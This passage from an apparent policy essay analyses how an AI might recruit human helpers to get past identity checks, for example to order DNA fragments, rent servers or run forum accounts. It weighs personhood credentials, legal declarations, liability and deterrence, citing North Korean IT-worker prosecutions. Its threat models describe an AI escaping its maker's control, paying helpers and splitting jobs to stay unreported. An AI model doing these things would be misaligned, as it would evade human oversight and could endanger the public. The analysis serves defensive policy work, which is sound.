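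It also fails if the buyer can see the result. If he pays all twelve voters in a tiny village, he can tell whether anyone cheated him by checking that his candidate got twelve votes. The problem is worse with the DNA order, because the parcel's arrival shows that the order was placed. Even if the firm stopped sending confirmations and tracking numbers, the AI would still find out whether the right fragment had reached the address it chose. The same applies to renting a server or opening a bank account, since the AI can check whether they work.

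### Who else controls the key

A vote-seller can restore the buyer's confidence by limiting how she can use her own voting key. In *Complete Knowledge*, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues consider a voter who keeps her key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The program inside signs ballots only for the buyer's candidate, and the processor can issue signed evidence that it is running this program. The buyer then has an enforceable promise that any vote she casts with that key will go to his candidate.

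Kelkar and colleagues call a key like this encumbered, and they point out that encumbrance defeats even voting systems built to resist coercion. An ordinary proof that the voter has her key doesn't reveal the encumbrance, because she and the sealed program can produce the proof together even though neither can use the key freely.

Their remedy is a proof of "complete knowledge", which shows that someone has full access to the key and could use it for anything. Producing the proof requires equipment through which the key, or enough information to work it out, passes in readable form. They describe two kinds of equipment, a sealed program that gives the user her own key on request and issues signed evidence that it does so, and a Bitcoin-mining chip.

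In the Bitcoin version, the prover must solve a series of puzzles within a time limit. Mining chips accept only unencrypted data, so solving enough puzzles means giving the chip data from which the key can be worked out. The time limit prevents a sealed processor from solving the puzzles in secret. A recent mining chip makes about two million times as many guesses per second as a fast ordinary processor, so even 10,000 sealed processors would together reach only about half a percent of its speed. Kelkar and colleagues built a working version with an outdated mining machine that cost around $100.

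Because most people don't own a mining machine, *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) arranges the calculation as a chain of steps that the prover must carry out one after another. This requires far fewer guesses, so honest users might be able to use standard hardware.

Requiring a proof of complete knowledge could make it harder for an AI to use hired helpers it doesn't trust. Such an AI might want a helper to encumber her key so that her account would follow only its instructions. If the service demanded the proof, she could still take the money and do something else, or close the account and report the offer. The AI would have to rely on her word, much as a vote buyer does in a secret ballot. The requirement wouldn't hinder an AI working with a convinced volunteer, whom it has no need to constrain.

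However, the DNA firm cannot use this proof to determine whether the scientist is working for the AI. The proof shows that someone *could* use the key to order fragment B, but whether she is working for the AI depends on what she *would* order if the AI named B. A person can be free to disobey instructions and still intend to follow them.

Kelkar and colleagues note that the proof guarantees only that "some entity" has full access, which might be whoever runs the equipment rather than the voter. They think this is enough to deter bribery when the same key controls the voter's money, because she won't want to reveal it to a stranger. Lysyanskaya and colleagues relied on the same reluctance in 1999, with the same exceptions for people who have little to lose or who trust the borrower.

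Complete knowledge also conflicts with hardware binding. A chip that never releases its key makes the key hard to copy, but it also prevents the owner from having the key in full. A service would have to decide whether to guard against helpers who lend their keys or helpers whose keys someone else has restricted, since it can't easily demand protection against both.

### Evidence, limits and consequences

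The argument applies to a firm that has only the record of the order. A helper and an independent customer can look very different to a bank that has seen the AI's payment, or to the head of a laboratory where nobody's work requires fragment A.

Such evidence has to be very accurate to be useful by itself, because helpers are presumably rare. Suppose the firm asks each customer's laboratory about the order, and the replies raise doubts about 30% of helpers and 1% of independent customers. If 100 of a million orders come from helpers, the firm will have doubts about 30 helpers and 9,999 independent customers. About one in 334 of the doubtful orders comes from a helper, compared with one in 10,000 of all orders. The replies are therefore a sensible basis for deciding whom to look at more closely, but if the firm refused all the doubtful orders, it would turn away more than 300 independent customers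 for every helper.

If the firm added another check of the same quality, based on unrelated evidence such as payment records, 9 helpers and about 100 honest customers would fail both checks. One doubtful order in twelve would then come from a helper, which may be enough to justify a phone call. But the other 91 of the 100 helpers would pass at least one check and be missed. The firm could catch more of them by investigating anyone who fails either check, but it would then also have to investigate about 20,000 honest customers.

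Numerical limits on credentials also bind a willing human, because enforcing them doesn't require knowing why she uses the credential. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger et al., 2006) presents a credential that its anonymous holder can use at most n times in each period. The limit is the same whether she is working for herself or for an AI.

Finally, people who are treated equally when they place an order may be treated differently later. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's design includes an optional way to identify an anonymous user whose transactions turn out to be illegal. A woman who knows she could be identified may turn the AI down. If forty of the hundred helpers did so, the firm would receive forty fewer of these orders without detecting any, and it would accept the other sixty as readily as before.

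## Holding the human answerable: declarations, liability and penalties

A scientist who expects to answer for a DNA order may refuse to place it for an AI, even if the firm could never have discovered whom she was working for. Much of ordinary law relies on this kind of accountability. A driver who hits a parked car owes its owner for the damage whatever her reason for driving, and the owner can claim the money without knowing that reason. The online equivalent is to make sure that somebody can punish a particular person for an act, whatever its purpose. How well this deters helpers depends on how likely they think punishment is and how much they would lose.

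### Suspending a pseudonym or suing a person

If a forum catches the holder of key 7 lending her account to an AI, it can quickly ban her pseudonym, 13, without going to court or learning her name. Adler and colleagues would also use the threat of such a ban against people who let their AI agents misbehave.

But the credential's privacy keeps the penalty small. The DNA firm knows her as 2 and can't learn that the forum has banned 13, so she loses only her forum account. If that account is worth $20 to her and the forum catches half of the people who lend theirs, her expected loss is $10. She would turn down an AI that offered her $5 to use the account, but probably not one that offered $50.

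A court can take a person's savings or freedom only if it can identify them. Scott Shambaugh, for example, could not have sued the operator of MJ Rathbun, who was anonymous. As Adler and colleagues concede, a personhood credential alone does not identify its holder, so it can't support the many legal proposals to make people pay for harm caused by their AI agents.

With Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's optional anonymity revocation, she would face the larger penalty without every website learning who she is, but she would have to trust whoever can reveal her name.

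The penalty should depend on what an AI could do with the access. Suspension seems adequate for a forum account, because the harm is limited and the AI would not pay a human helper much to get one. For DNA or a rented server, the AI might pay thousands of dollars, and the threat of losing a customer account is unlikely to deter a helper offered that much.

### A duty to declare a principal

Some laws also require a person to state whom she is acting for. The best-known American example is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda. It aims to let the public know who is behind a message, and it doesn't forbid anyone to speak for a foreign government.

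The Act covers anyone, paid or unpaid, who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and does certain kinds of work for it in the United States, such as lobbying officials, trying to influence public opinion on policy, or raising money. The principal can be a government, a political party, a company or, in most cases, a person abroad. Those covered must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work, then report on their activities and money every six months. The department publishes the filings. The Act exempts some activities, including ordinary commerce, academic work and representing a client in court.

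The word "request" makes this test wider than the legal definition of agency, which depends on control. In 1982 a federal appeals court applied the test to the Irish Northern Aid Committee, a New York group that raised money for Irish republicans. The court said a request falls somewhere between a command and a plea. A foreign principal may have made a request if it asked a particular person to do a particular thing, even if it has no power over her.

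A similar test for AIs would cover the convinced volunteer better than agency law does. If an AI asked her to order fragment A and she did, she acted at its request, even if she was free to ignore it. The test would still miss a volunteer who, once convinced, later came up with the idea of placing an order herself.

A wilful violation of FARA can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, but prosecutions have been rare. The Justice Department's Inspector General counted seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. More followed after the 2016 election. In 2018 Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included unregistered lobbying for Ukraine. A year later a jury acquitted the lawyer Gregory Craig of misleading the department about related work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges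 under the Act for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

The number of prosecutions understates the Act's effect, since the department usually writes to people first and asks them to register. Lobbyists with reputations and other clients to protect have good reasons to comply. A letter is much less likely to persuade someone who has agreed to work secretly for a foreign state or an AI, and the department may not know where to send it.

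FARA doesn't apply to the scientist. An AI is not a foreign principal, although a foreign government that runs one might be, and buying DNA is neither lobbying nor publicity. A legislature could create a similar duty for people who act at an AI's request, but it would have to be narrow. Otherwise the person who brought beer to a convention on an agent's instructions would have had to register first. A more practical rule would require a declaration only for a few sensitive transactions, such as buying DNA, renting a large amount of computing power, or opening a bank account that someone else will control.

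### What a false declaration is good for

The DNA firm can't tell whether a customer who answers "myself" is telling the truth when they sign the form. A false answer can still be useful later, because it is often easier to prove that someone lied than to prove what their purpose was.

American gun shops already use a declaration like this. Customers must state on a federal form whether they are the actual buyer of the gun. In 2009 Bruce Abramski, a former police officer in Virginia, answered yes when buying a pistol for his uncle, who had sent him a cheque for $400. The shop could not have told from the sale that he was buying for someone else. Federal agents later found a receipt from the uncle while searching Abramski's home in an investigation of another crime. He was convicted and sentenced to five years' probation. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the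 conviction by five votes to four, even though the uncle could legally have bought the gun himself.

Prosecutors had to show that Abramski knew he was buying for someone else and that his answer mattered to the sale, but not that either man meant any harm. If the scientist signed a similar form and her messages with the AI later came to light, a prosecutor could make a case without proving what the AI wanted or that she shared its goal. Without the form, she could say that nobody had asked her whether she was acting for someone else.

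The wording of the declaration matters a great deal. "Has anyone, including an AI system, asked or paid you to place this order?" has an answer that messages and bank records can contradict, whereas "Whose purpose does this order serve?" raises the difficulties about converts and mixed motives. The first question also gives some protection to a worker who has been careless about who her client is, because it prompts her to find out before she signs.

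An AI may leave better evidence than a human conspirator would. If it runs on a company's servers, the company may have logs of its conversations, and one set of logs could identify every helper it recruited. There would be much less evidence if the AI ran on equipment that a helper controlled.

A declaration does little to sort customers at the time of sale, because anyone can write "myself" on an order form. Economists have shown that voluntary disclosure can be informative, but this depends on people being able to prove what they disclose. Those with good news will then reveal it, and others will draw conclusions about those who stay silent. Adler and colleagues apply this "unraveling result" to AI agents and argue that people who supervise their agents properly will want to verify them, so an unverified agent will begin to look suspicious.

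### If the principal is an AI

Even if the scientist truthfully names an AI, the firm can't sue it, because an AI lacks the legal capacity to be a principal. Liability has to fall on people or companies connected with the AI.

The scientist is the easiest to hold liable. She made the contract in her own name, so she owes the price and may be responsible for harm she should have foreseen. She is worse off than if she had secretly been buying for a rival laboratory, because a laboratory could share the liability and would normally have to reimburse her.

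The company that runs the AI could also be held liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also argues that a company can't escape liability by saying its agent is unpredictable. In negligence law, it is generally enough that the company could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm, even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen. According to the paper, enough agents have now exceeded their instructions that a company ought to know the risk.

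This is persuasive for an agent that deletes a customer's files. It is less clear that a court would treat an AI recruiting a scientist for its own project as the same kind of harm. Strict liability would avoid the question by making whoever deploys the AI pay without proof of carelessness, but *Law at the Speed of AI* describes strict liability as an open legal issue. It also warns that companies may avoid agents altogether if they cannot practically manage or insure against the liability.

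The developer may be liable too. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case concerns OpenAI's own conduct, so California does not have to show whose intentions the models were carrying out.

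None of this helps much if the AI has copied itself onto servers that its maker doesn't control. The maker might have to pay for letting it escape, but couldn't necessarily stop it. The people a court could reach who could still influence the AI would be its helpers, including the scientist and whoever rented the servers.

### Registering the AI

Several recent proposals would give AI systems their own legal identity. They differ on whether the AI would be something like property or a company.

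*Law at the Speed of AI* favours treating AI systems as property. Its scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or organisations. Each registration would include legal terms that software can check whenever the agent acts, and the agent's authority could be revoked. The paper proposes that organisations admit only registered agents.

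*How to Count AIs* favours something closer to a company. The paper opens with a householder who accepts an AI assistant's offer to improve her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' AIs. Three months later, FBI agents arrive to ask why her home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and each one that can still be questioned says it followed instructions.

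The paper distinguishes two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's action to a human, and "thick" identity means telling one AI actor from another so that the law can penalise the right one. Its solution to both is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate traceable to identifiable owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Since an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, the paper expects AIs to guard their A-corp's assets and avoid conduct that would lead a court to seize those assets.

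Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, worry about AIs with no owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its creator dies. They treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, so an AI could be subject to penalties without getting a vote. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest and sell a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might similarly seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software.

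The comparison with ships is weaker for software because, unlike a ship, a seized program can have copies running elsewhere. Seizing money looks more promising, if the AI keeps it where a court can reach it.

Registration would address the problem of willing helpers mainly by making payments to them easier to trace. If banks dealt with AIs only through registered entities, an AI that wanted to pay the scientist would have to use a traceable account or find someone to pay her from a personal one, and either would give investigators another name to look into. Registration would also give honest AI businesses a lawful way to hire people, which might make unexplained payments from personal accounts stand out.

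But a willing helper can also own an A-corp, so an AI that needs an identifiable owner has to persuade only one person to sign the papers, much as Karnofsky imagined human allies buying property on AIs' behalf. That person would at least be answerable. The threat of losing assets also does not deter an AI that expects to achieve its goal with a single crime, because it would have no further use for the money. And if the scientist types the DNA order herself, the firm has no AI registration to check.

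### Americans who lent their names

The closest real parallel to a willing helper comes from a series of US prosecutions. Sanctions forbid American companies from doing business with North Korea, but it sends IT workers to get remote jobs with them and uses the workers' salaries to help pay for its weapons programmes. The workers need Americans to receive company laptops and make the work appear to be done in the United States. Many of these schemes use stolen identities, but some Americans have lent their own.

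Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong worked in a nail salon in Maryland. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, a man in China submitted a CV in Vong's name in January 2023 that falsely claimed a degree and 16 years of experience in software development. In March Vong attended an online interview with the chief executive of a Virginia company and showed his genuine driving licence and passport. The company hired him for a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised him to receive a government identity card. Vong installed remote-access software on his work laptop, and the man in China used it to do the job.

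In *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*, Gerut (2025) reports that the company fired Vong after it applied for a security clearance for him and learned that he might have a second job. The chief executive then showed Vong's picture to the developer who had conducted an earlier interview, and the developer said it wasn't the man he had interviewed or worked with. The company already had screenshots from both interviews. Vong told the FBI that his recruiter had approached him through a mobile game and assured him that the arrangement was legal.

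Three other men lent their names between 2019 and 2022. One of them, Alexander Paul Travis, was serving in the US Army. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* lists video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting among the checks that the scheme passed. The department had earlier reported that all three men knew the workers were outside the country, and that Travis and Jason Salazar took drug tests on the workers' behalf.

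The most recent case involves John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defence contractor with a top secret clearance. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that people using Kurrle's identity made at least 88 job applications in 2025 and received nine offers. The longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. A California company ended another job after a video call to confirm his eligibility to work, because the person on the screen didn't match Kurrle's age or appearance. Kurrle says he didn't know about the connection to North Korea. He also admitted using a third person's identity without permission.

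| Helper | His pay | How the scheme came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vong | An unstated share of more than $970,000 in salaries from 13 companies | A clearance check suggested a second job | 15 months in prison |
| Travis | At least $51,397 | Not announced | 12 months in prison, $193,265 forfeited |
| Salazar | At least $4,500 | Not announced | $409,876 forfeited |
| Audricus Phagnasay | At least $3,450 | Not announced | $681,926 forfeited |
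| Kurrle | Not announced | One employer saw the wrong face on a video call | Sentencing due on 28 January 2027 |

The department's announcement lists a prison term only for Travis. The three forfeitures total about $1.29 million, close to the $1.28 million that companies paid in salaries under the scheme. The court seems to have held the men responsible for nearly all the money, although most of it had gone overseas.

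The face check in Kurrle's case worked because somebody else appeared on camera. If he had taken the call himself, as Vong did, the company would have seen the right man with the right documents. Vong was exposed by information from outside the identity check, and then by a comparison between the person who had shown the passport and the person doing the work. The DNA firm couldn't make that comparison, because the scientist really does place the order.

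All five men pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors could focus on the lies told to employers and did not need to show that the men wanted to help North Korea. An AI's helpers might also be held responsible without proof of their motives, though perhaps not on the same charge. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so a scientist who had dealt only with an AI probably couldn't be convicted of it. She might not have committed fraud either, since the DNA firm received its full price. A specific offence of making a false declaration would be a more reliable basis for prosecution.

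Helpers who use stolen identities have received comparable or longer sentences. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two men who each received 18 months. One, Matthew Knoot, had earned $15,100 before an FBI search of his home ended his part in the scheme. Kejia Wang, whose scheme used the identities of at least 80 people, received 108 months, according to a separate Justice Department announcement.

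Enforcement has picked up. By May 2026 the department had secured eight sentences against American "laptop farmers" in five months. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that authorities raided dozens of such operations in Texas in October. Nobody knows how many helpers remain undiscovered, so these numbers don't show how likely a helper is to be caught.

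### Weighing the penalty against the fee

A simple condition describes when a penalty should deter someone who is acting for money:

chance of punishment × penalty > gain.

Suppose an AI offers the scientist $500 to order the DNA. She thinks there is a 1% chance of being caught, and that she would then lose $100,000 in fines, legal costs and earnings. Her expected loss is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000, twice the fee, so she should refuse. With that penalty, she should refuse whenever the chance of being caught is above 0.5%.

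The same calculation applies to the men who lent their names, with their reported pay as the gain and the forfeiture as the penalty. For Phagnasay, the arrangement was a bad bargain if the chance of being caught was more than about 0.5%. For Salazar the figure was about 1.1%, and for Travis about 27%. Travis's figure would be lower if it also accounted for a year in prison.

They took the money anyway. They may have thought they were very unlikely to be caught, or may not have known that a court could order them to forfeit far more than they had earned. The condition depends on what a helper believes when she receives the offer. A penalty she has never heard of won't deter her, which is another reason for the order form to include both the question and the punishment for lying.

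An AI with money can respond by paying helpers more. If each helper faces a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty, the AI has to offer each one more than $1,000 instead of almost nothing. With forty helpers, each round of orders would cost over $40,000. In this respect, liability works like a tax on human help. It would constrain an AI that has to earn money in small amounts without attracting attention, but hardly affect one that has stolen a fortune.

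Larger payments are also easier to notice. If a fee of $2,000 raised the chance of discovery from 1% to 3%, the expected loss would rise to $3,000 and the scientist should still refuse. Bank monitoring and liability therefore reinforce each other, as long as the AI pays through banks. Raising the chance of discovery is probably a better use of effort than raising the penalty, because criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment.

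### Where deterrence fails

The condition gives the wrong result for several kinds of helper. The figures below are illustrative.

| Helper | Gain to her | Chance of punishment, in her opinion | What she could lose | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with savings | $500 | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Volunteer who believes in the goal | As good as $50,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | No |
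| Worker who thinks her client is human | $500 | 0% | $100,000 | $0 | No |
| Person with $2,000 to her name | $500 | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | No |

The volunteer is the hardest to deter. If she believes the research will save thousands of lives, she may see a 1% chance of ruin as a small sacrifice. Raising the penalty to $1 million would make her expected loss $10,000, still much less than the goal is worth to her. The threat of prison might deter less committed volunteers. Others may expect the AI to become powerful enough to protect them, and so discount any penalty a court could impose.

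A worker who doesn't know her client is an AI has no reason to think about punishment. Making her liable for carelessness would give her a reason to ask questions, but she can't rely on the labels on RentAHuman for answers. Putting the duty to check on the marketplace would make more sense, because it can demand information from the people and agents posting jobs and has a business to lose.

Someone with little money can't pay a large judgment, so most of it has no effect on her. A court ordered Phagnasay to forfeit almost 200 times what he is known to have earned, and it may never collect most of that. The threat of prison can still deter people without savings, because they value their freedom. This is a reason to back the most important declarations with criminal penalties. But a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a plaintiff seeking damages usually needs to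 show only that her account is more likely true than not.

Penalties may not prevent irreversible harm even when they deter most people. Suppose an AI approaches 100 scientists, and the threat of punishment leaves each with an independent 1% chance of agreeing to help. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Penalties this effective would stop an AI that needs a hundred helpers to flood a forum, but if it needs only one person to order the last fragment of a dangerous virus, it will probably find one, and convicting that person afterwards won't stop an outbreak.

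## What the checks gain against an AI seeking helpers, and what they cost

Much of what an AI might want from people, such as rented servers, bank accounts or a crowd of supporters on a forum, would require many helpers, or repeated help from the same few. The checks are more useful in these cases than against an AI that needs one person's help only once.

The table compares five schemes, assuming for each one that a service demands it from every customer. An "identified principal" scheme gives the service the legal name of the person responsible for the account. A "declared principal" scheme also makes her sign a statement of whom she acts for. This scheme requires her name because nobody can punish an anonymous signer for lying.

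| Scheme | AI with no human | AI with fake accounts | Deceived helper | Paid helper | Convinced volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential alone | Stops: the AI has nobody to enrol | Stops: invented people can't enrol | Limits: each person can open only a few accounts | Limits: the same cap applies, and the AI pays for each person | Limits: the same cap applies, but there is no fee |
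| Delegation credential alone | Stops: nobody has signed a permission | Misses: an invented person with an email address can sign one | Limits: the software can't exceed what she permitted | Misses: she signs whatever the AI wants | Misses: she signs too, and for nothing |
| The two combined | Stops: the AI has neither a person nor a permission | Stops: only an enrolled person can sign | Limits: she has few accounts, each with a bounded permission | Limits numbers only: she will sign any permission | Limits numbers only: she will too |
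| Identified principal | Stops: the AI has no legal name to give | Mostly stops: the AI needs forged or stolen documents | Misses, but investigators can later ask her who hired her | Deters some: a court could punish her | Deters few: she accepts the risk |
| Declared principal | Stops: the AI has no legal name to give | Mostly stops: the AI still needs documents | Warns: the question prompts her to find out who her client is | Deters more: a lie is easier to prove than a motive | Deters few: she lies, or truthfully writes "myself" |

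Here, "stops" means stops when the issuer is honest and nobody has stolen a key. Even then, no scheme stops any of the three kinds of helper. The schemes mainly make an AI find human helpers, so their value depends largely on how hard that is.

### What recruiting people costs an AI

Attackers seem to have found it easier to recruit people than to make convincing fakes. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin spoke with the teams behind Worldcoin and Proof of Humanity, a register whose members upload videos of themselves and vouch for each other. His *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) reports that neither team was seeing many deepfake attacks, because hiring low-wage workers to sign up was cheap and easy. Buterin expected many people to scan their eyes for $30 while holding up a code that gave someone else control of the ID.

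At that price, an AI could still fake a small movement cheaply. Enrolling forty helpers with three issuers each would cost $3,600, and the AI would get its 120 forum accounts. The checks would make a mass movement very expensive to fake. To match the bot comments on net neutrality, the AI would need six million helpers, who would cost $540 million if it could find that many people and the price didn't rise.

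Recruitment also takes time. Software can open a thousand accounts in an afternoon if nothing checks for a human, whereas Humanity Protocol took two months to get forty people to agree to a date using four fake Tinder profiles. More profiles would have sped this up, but each person still has to read the messages, decide and turn up. An AI trying to spread across rented servers would have to wait for people to sign the contracts, which would give a hosting company or the police more time to notice.

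Charging more for extra accounts works well against a lone impostor, but an AI can reduce the charge by spreading its accounts across more helpers. Buterin suggests letting people have several accounts at a service but charging $N² for N of them, so that one costs $1 and ten cost $100. An AI with one helper would pay 120² = $14,400 for 120 accounts. With forty helpers who open three each, it would pay 40 × 3² = $360 for the same number.

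Buterin's other remedy is to let anyone who has sold an ID enrol again, which cancels the one she sold. Buyers would then have little reason to pay much for an ID. This could make hired helpers unreliable for an AI. But it would not stop someone from renting out her ID for an afternoon, and a volunteer would not want to cancel hers.

### The chance that somebody talks

Every helper is also a possible witness. Suppose each has a chance q of reporting the AI, independently of the others. The chance that one helper stays silent is 1 − q, and the chance that all n of them do is (1 − q)^n, so

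Pr(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 2%, the chance rises quickly with the number of helpers.

| Helpers | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

The chance of a report grows with time as well as with the number of helpers. If the 2% is the chance per month, five helpers who work for a year give 60 opportunities for a report, and the chance of at least one is about 70%.

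People who turn the AI down can also report it, and they have less to lose by doing so than its helpers do. Suppose one in ten people the AI approaches agrees to help. To get five helpers, it must approach fifty people, and 45 will refuse. If each of them has a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. This may be the best reason to think that forcing an AI to recruit is worthwhile, but it applies only if the offer looks suspicious, and an advertisement for someone to collect a parcel usually doesn't look suspicious.

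The figure of 87% for a hundred helpers assumes that they decide independently, which members of a movement or a close online community would not. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody in the group would ever talk, and a 20% chance that each member has a 10% chance of talking. The average is still 2% per helper, but the chance of a report from a hundred of them falls to 20%, because adding members to a group in which nobody would talk adds no risk.

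Helpers' ignorance also lowers the chance of a report. If 90 of the hundred think they are running errands for a human client, only ten know enough to report an AI, and the chance falls to 18%. An AI can keep helpers ignorant by splitting a job into harmless pieces, but then it can't ask them to do anything obviously strange. An AI that needs only a handful of people faces little risk of being reported anyway.

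The North Korean schemes offer little sign that helpers come forward. Neither Vong nor Kurrle reported himself or his recruiter, but both faced prison if they confessed. This suggests that offering immunity and a reward would be a fairly cheap improvement. A reward of $5,000 might well persuade someone to report an AI that had paid them $500 to order DNA. If immunity and a reward raised q from 2% to 10%, the chance that at least one of five helpers would report the AI would rise from 10% to 41%. America's securities regulator already pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases.

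### Everyone else's inconvenience

Critics of the checks can accept all of this and still object that the checks mostly burden honest people. A paid helper passes the check in a minute and goes on helping the AI. Most people who fail it lack the right phone, document or fingerprints.

In a July 2026 statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape*, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union cites findings that about one in ten people in the United States, and more than a fifth of those over 65, do not own a smartphone (Stanley, 2026). If a service with a million typical American customers began to accept only credentials kept on a smartphone, it would shut out about 100,000 of them. If a hundred of the customers were secretly working for AIs, the check would probably shut out none of those hundred, since an AI would choose helpers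 who had smartphones.

Stanley's testimony on fraud against the government includes an example of a check aimed at the wrong target. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that federal agencies made $186 billion of improper payments in 2025. But 82% of the improper payments it identified were overpayments to people or organisations that were entitled to some payment, which better proof of identity would not have prevented.

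Exclusion could be much wider in poorer countries. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They hope personhood credentials might be easier to get and so give some of these people access to services, which is plausible if the issuer doesn't require documents. But biometric checks can fail too. DiResta points out that manual work can wear away fingerprints, and that failed checks in India's Aadhaar identity system have reportedly kept people from food rations they were entitled to.

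Many of these exclusions are avoidable. Stanley wants people to have a right to use physical documents and government offices to offer a real in-person alternative. An in-person option would hardly weaken a check against AI, because an AI can't walk into an office. Letting people upload a photograph of a driving licence would be more dangerous, though probably cheaper for a company.

### When proof becomes easy to ask for

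Proving who you are online is a nuisance, so most websites don't ask. Stanley argues that an easy digital proof would remove this restraint and create "a checkpoint society where we get asked for ID at every turn," including by shops, parks and news sites. Stanley expects companies' stated reasons to include screening out AI bots and keeping out people they have already banned, which are two of the main uses that Adler and colleagues propose for personhood credentials.

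Stanley mainly criticises the mobile driving licence, which an estimated 20 American states have introduced. It can carry a name, an address and a licence number. Stanley says that a badly designed digital ID would work like "an electronic ankle bracelet monitor that we cannot escape." Only people who pay can read the international standard behind these licences, and it has contained provisions that would let a central body track when people show their licences. Stanley is not sure whether the latest version still contains them.

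A personhood credential would avoid much of this. Stanley's own list of safeguards includes limits on tracking much like those in Adler and colleagues' definition. But it would not stop the demands from multiplying. Website operators might even ask for an anonymous credential more readily than for a passport, since they could truthfully say that they learn nobody's name. People without phones would still be shut out.

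Officials also find new uses for a credential once most people have one. DiResta traces this in the American Social Security number, which began in 1936 as a way to record pension contributions. The card carried a notice that it was not for identification. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in new systems that identified people. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, banks had to collect it from 1970, and private companies began using it because almost everyone had one. Each step was convenient, and nobody had to decide to create a national identity number.

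A personhood credential adopted to keep bots off forums could spread to other uses in the same way. A law could limit where services may demand it, as Stanley proposes. Passing that law before the credential became popular would be wise, because companies that relied on it would lobby to keep it.

### The people who issue the credentials

Whoever decides who counts as a person has the power to exclude people. Stanley warns of systems that let an issuer remotely revoke an ID in someone's digital wallet without due process, perhaps because she opposes the government. Short expiry dates help against thieves, but they also make exclusion easier, because an issuer can simply decline to renew an ID.

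Buterin describes how a government could gain control of millions of IDs by making citizens scan their irises while showing a code that belongs to the state. Each person would still have only one ID, but the state would be using those millions of IDs. An AI with influence over such a government would not need to recruit helpers one at a time.

A single helper inside an issuer could be just as valuable. Buterin notes that one malicious or hacked maker of iris scanners could create an unlimited number of fake people. The calculation about forty helpers and 120 accounts would then no longer apply, because one employee with the right access could supply a million credentials. Buterin proposes making it possible to prove which maker's device enrolled each person, so that services can reject a bad maker's IDs. Honest people who had enrolled with that maker would also lose their IDs, at least until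 they enrolled elsewhere.

Private issuers may still rely on the state or keep central records. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) found that several rely on government documents. ID.me, an American company, claims over 157 million users, far more than World, and keeps scans of documents and faces in a central database. The privately run systems most Americans encounter are therefore likely to protect privacy much less than the ones cryptographers design.

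Thailand, Kenya and the Philippines have either disputed World's claim to delete biometric data or prohibited its rollout, and Colombia ordered it to close permanently. An issuer can also go bankrupt, leaving its users to find another at short notice. DiResta fears a "personhood oligopoly" in which a few issuers control access to work and payments. Having three issuers instead of one reduces this danger, but it gives the AI with forty helpers 120 accounts instead of 40. Letting people leave an issuer they distrust seems worth the extra accounts.

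### A badge that readers may misunderstand

Suppose a forum has 10,000 human members and an AI runs another 10,000 accounts there. The forum introduces a personhood check and puts "verified human" beside every account that passes. With forty helpers, the AI keeps 120 accounts. Its share of the accounts falls from 50% to about 1.2%.

The 120 remaining accounts now have a badge, and readers may trust them more than they trusted any account before. The AI would still have less influence overall unless the badge made each account more than 83 times as persuasive, since 10,000 ÷ 120 is about 83. An increase that large is very unlikely in a vote or an argument with many participants.

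However, a romance scammer may need only one trusted account, and the badge could make this kind of fraud easier. The label is also untrue if software writes every message. "A person opened this account" would be more accurate.

Adler and colleagues worry that people will also discount what members without a badge say, or call it disinformation. A dissident who is afraid to enrol could then be dismissed as a bot.

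### A link that someone can open

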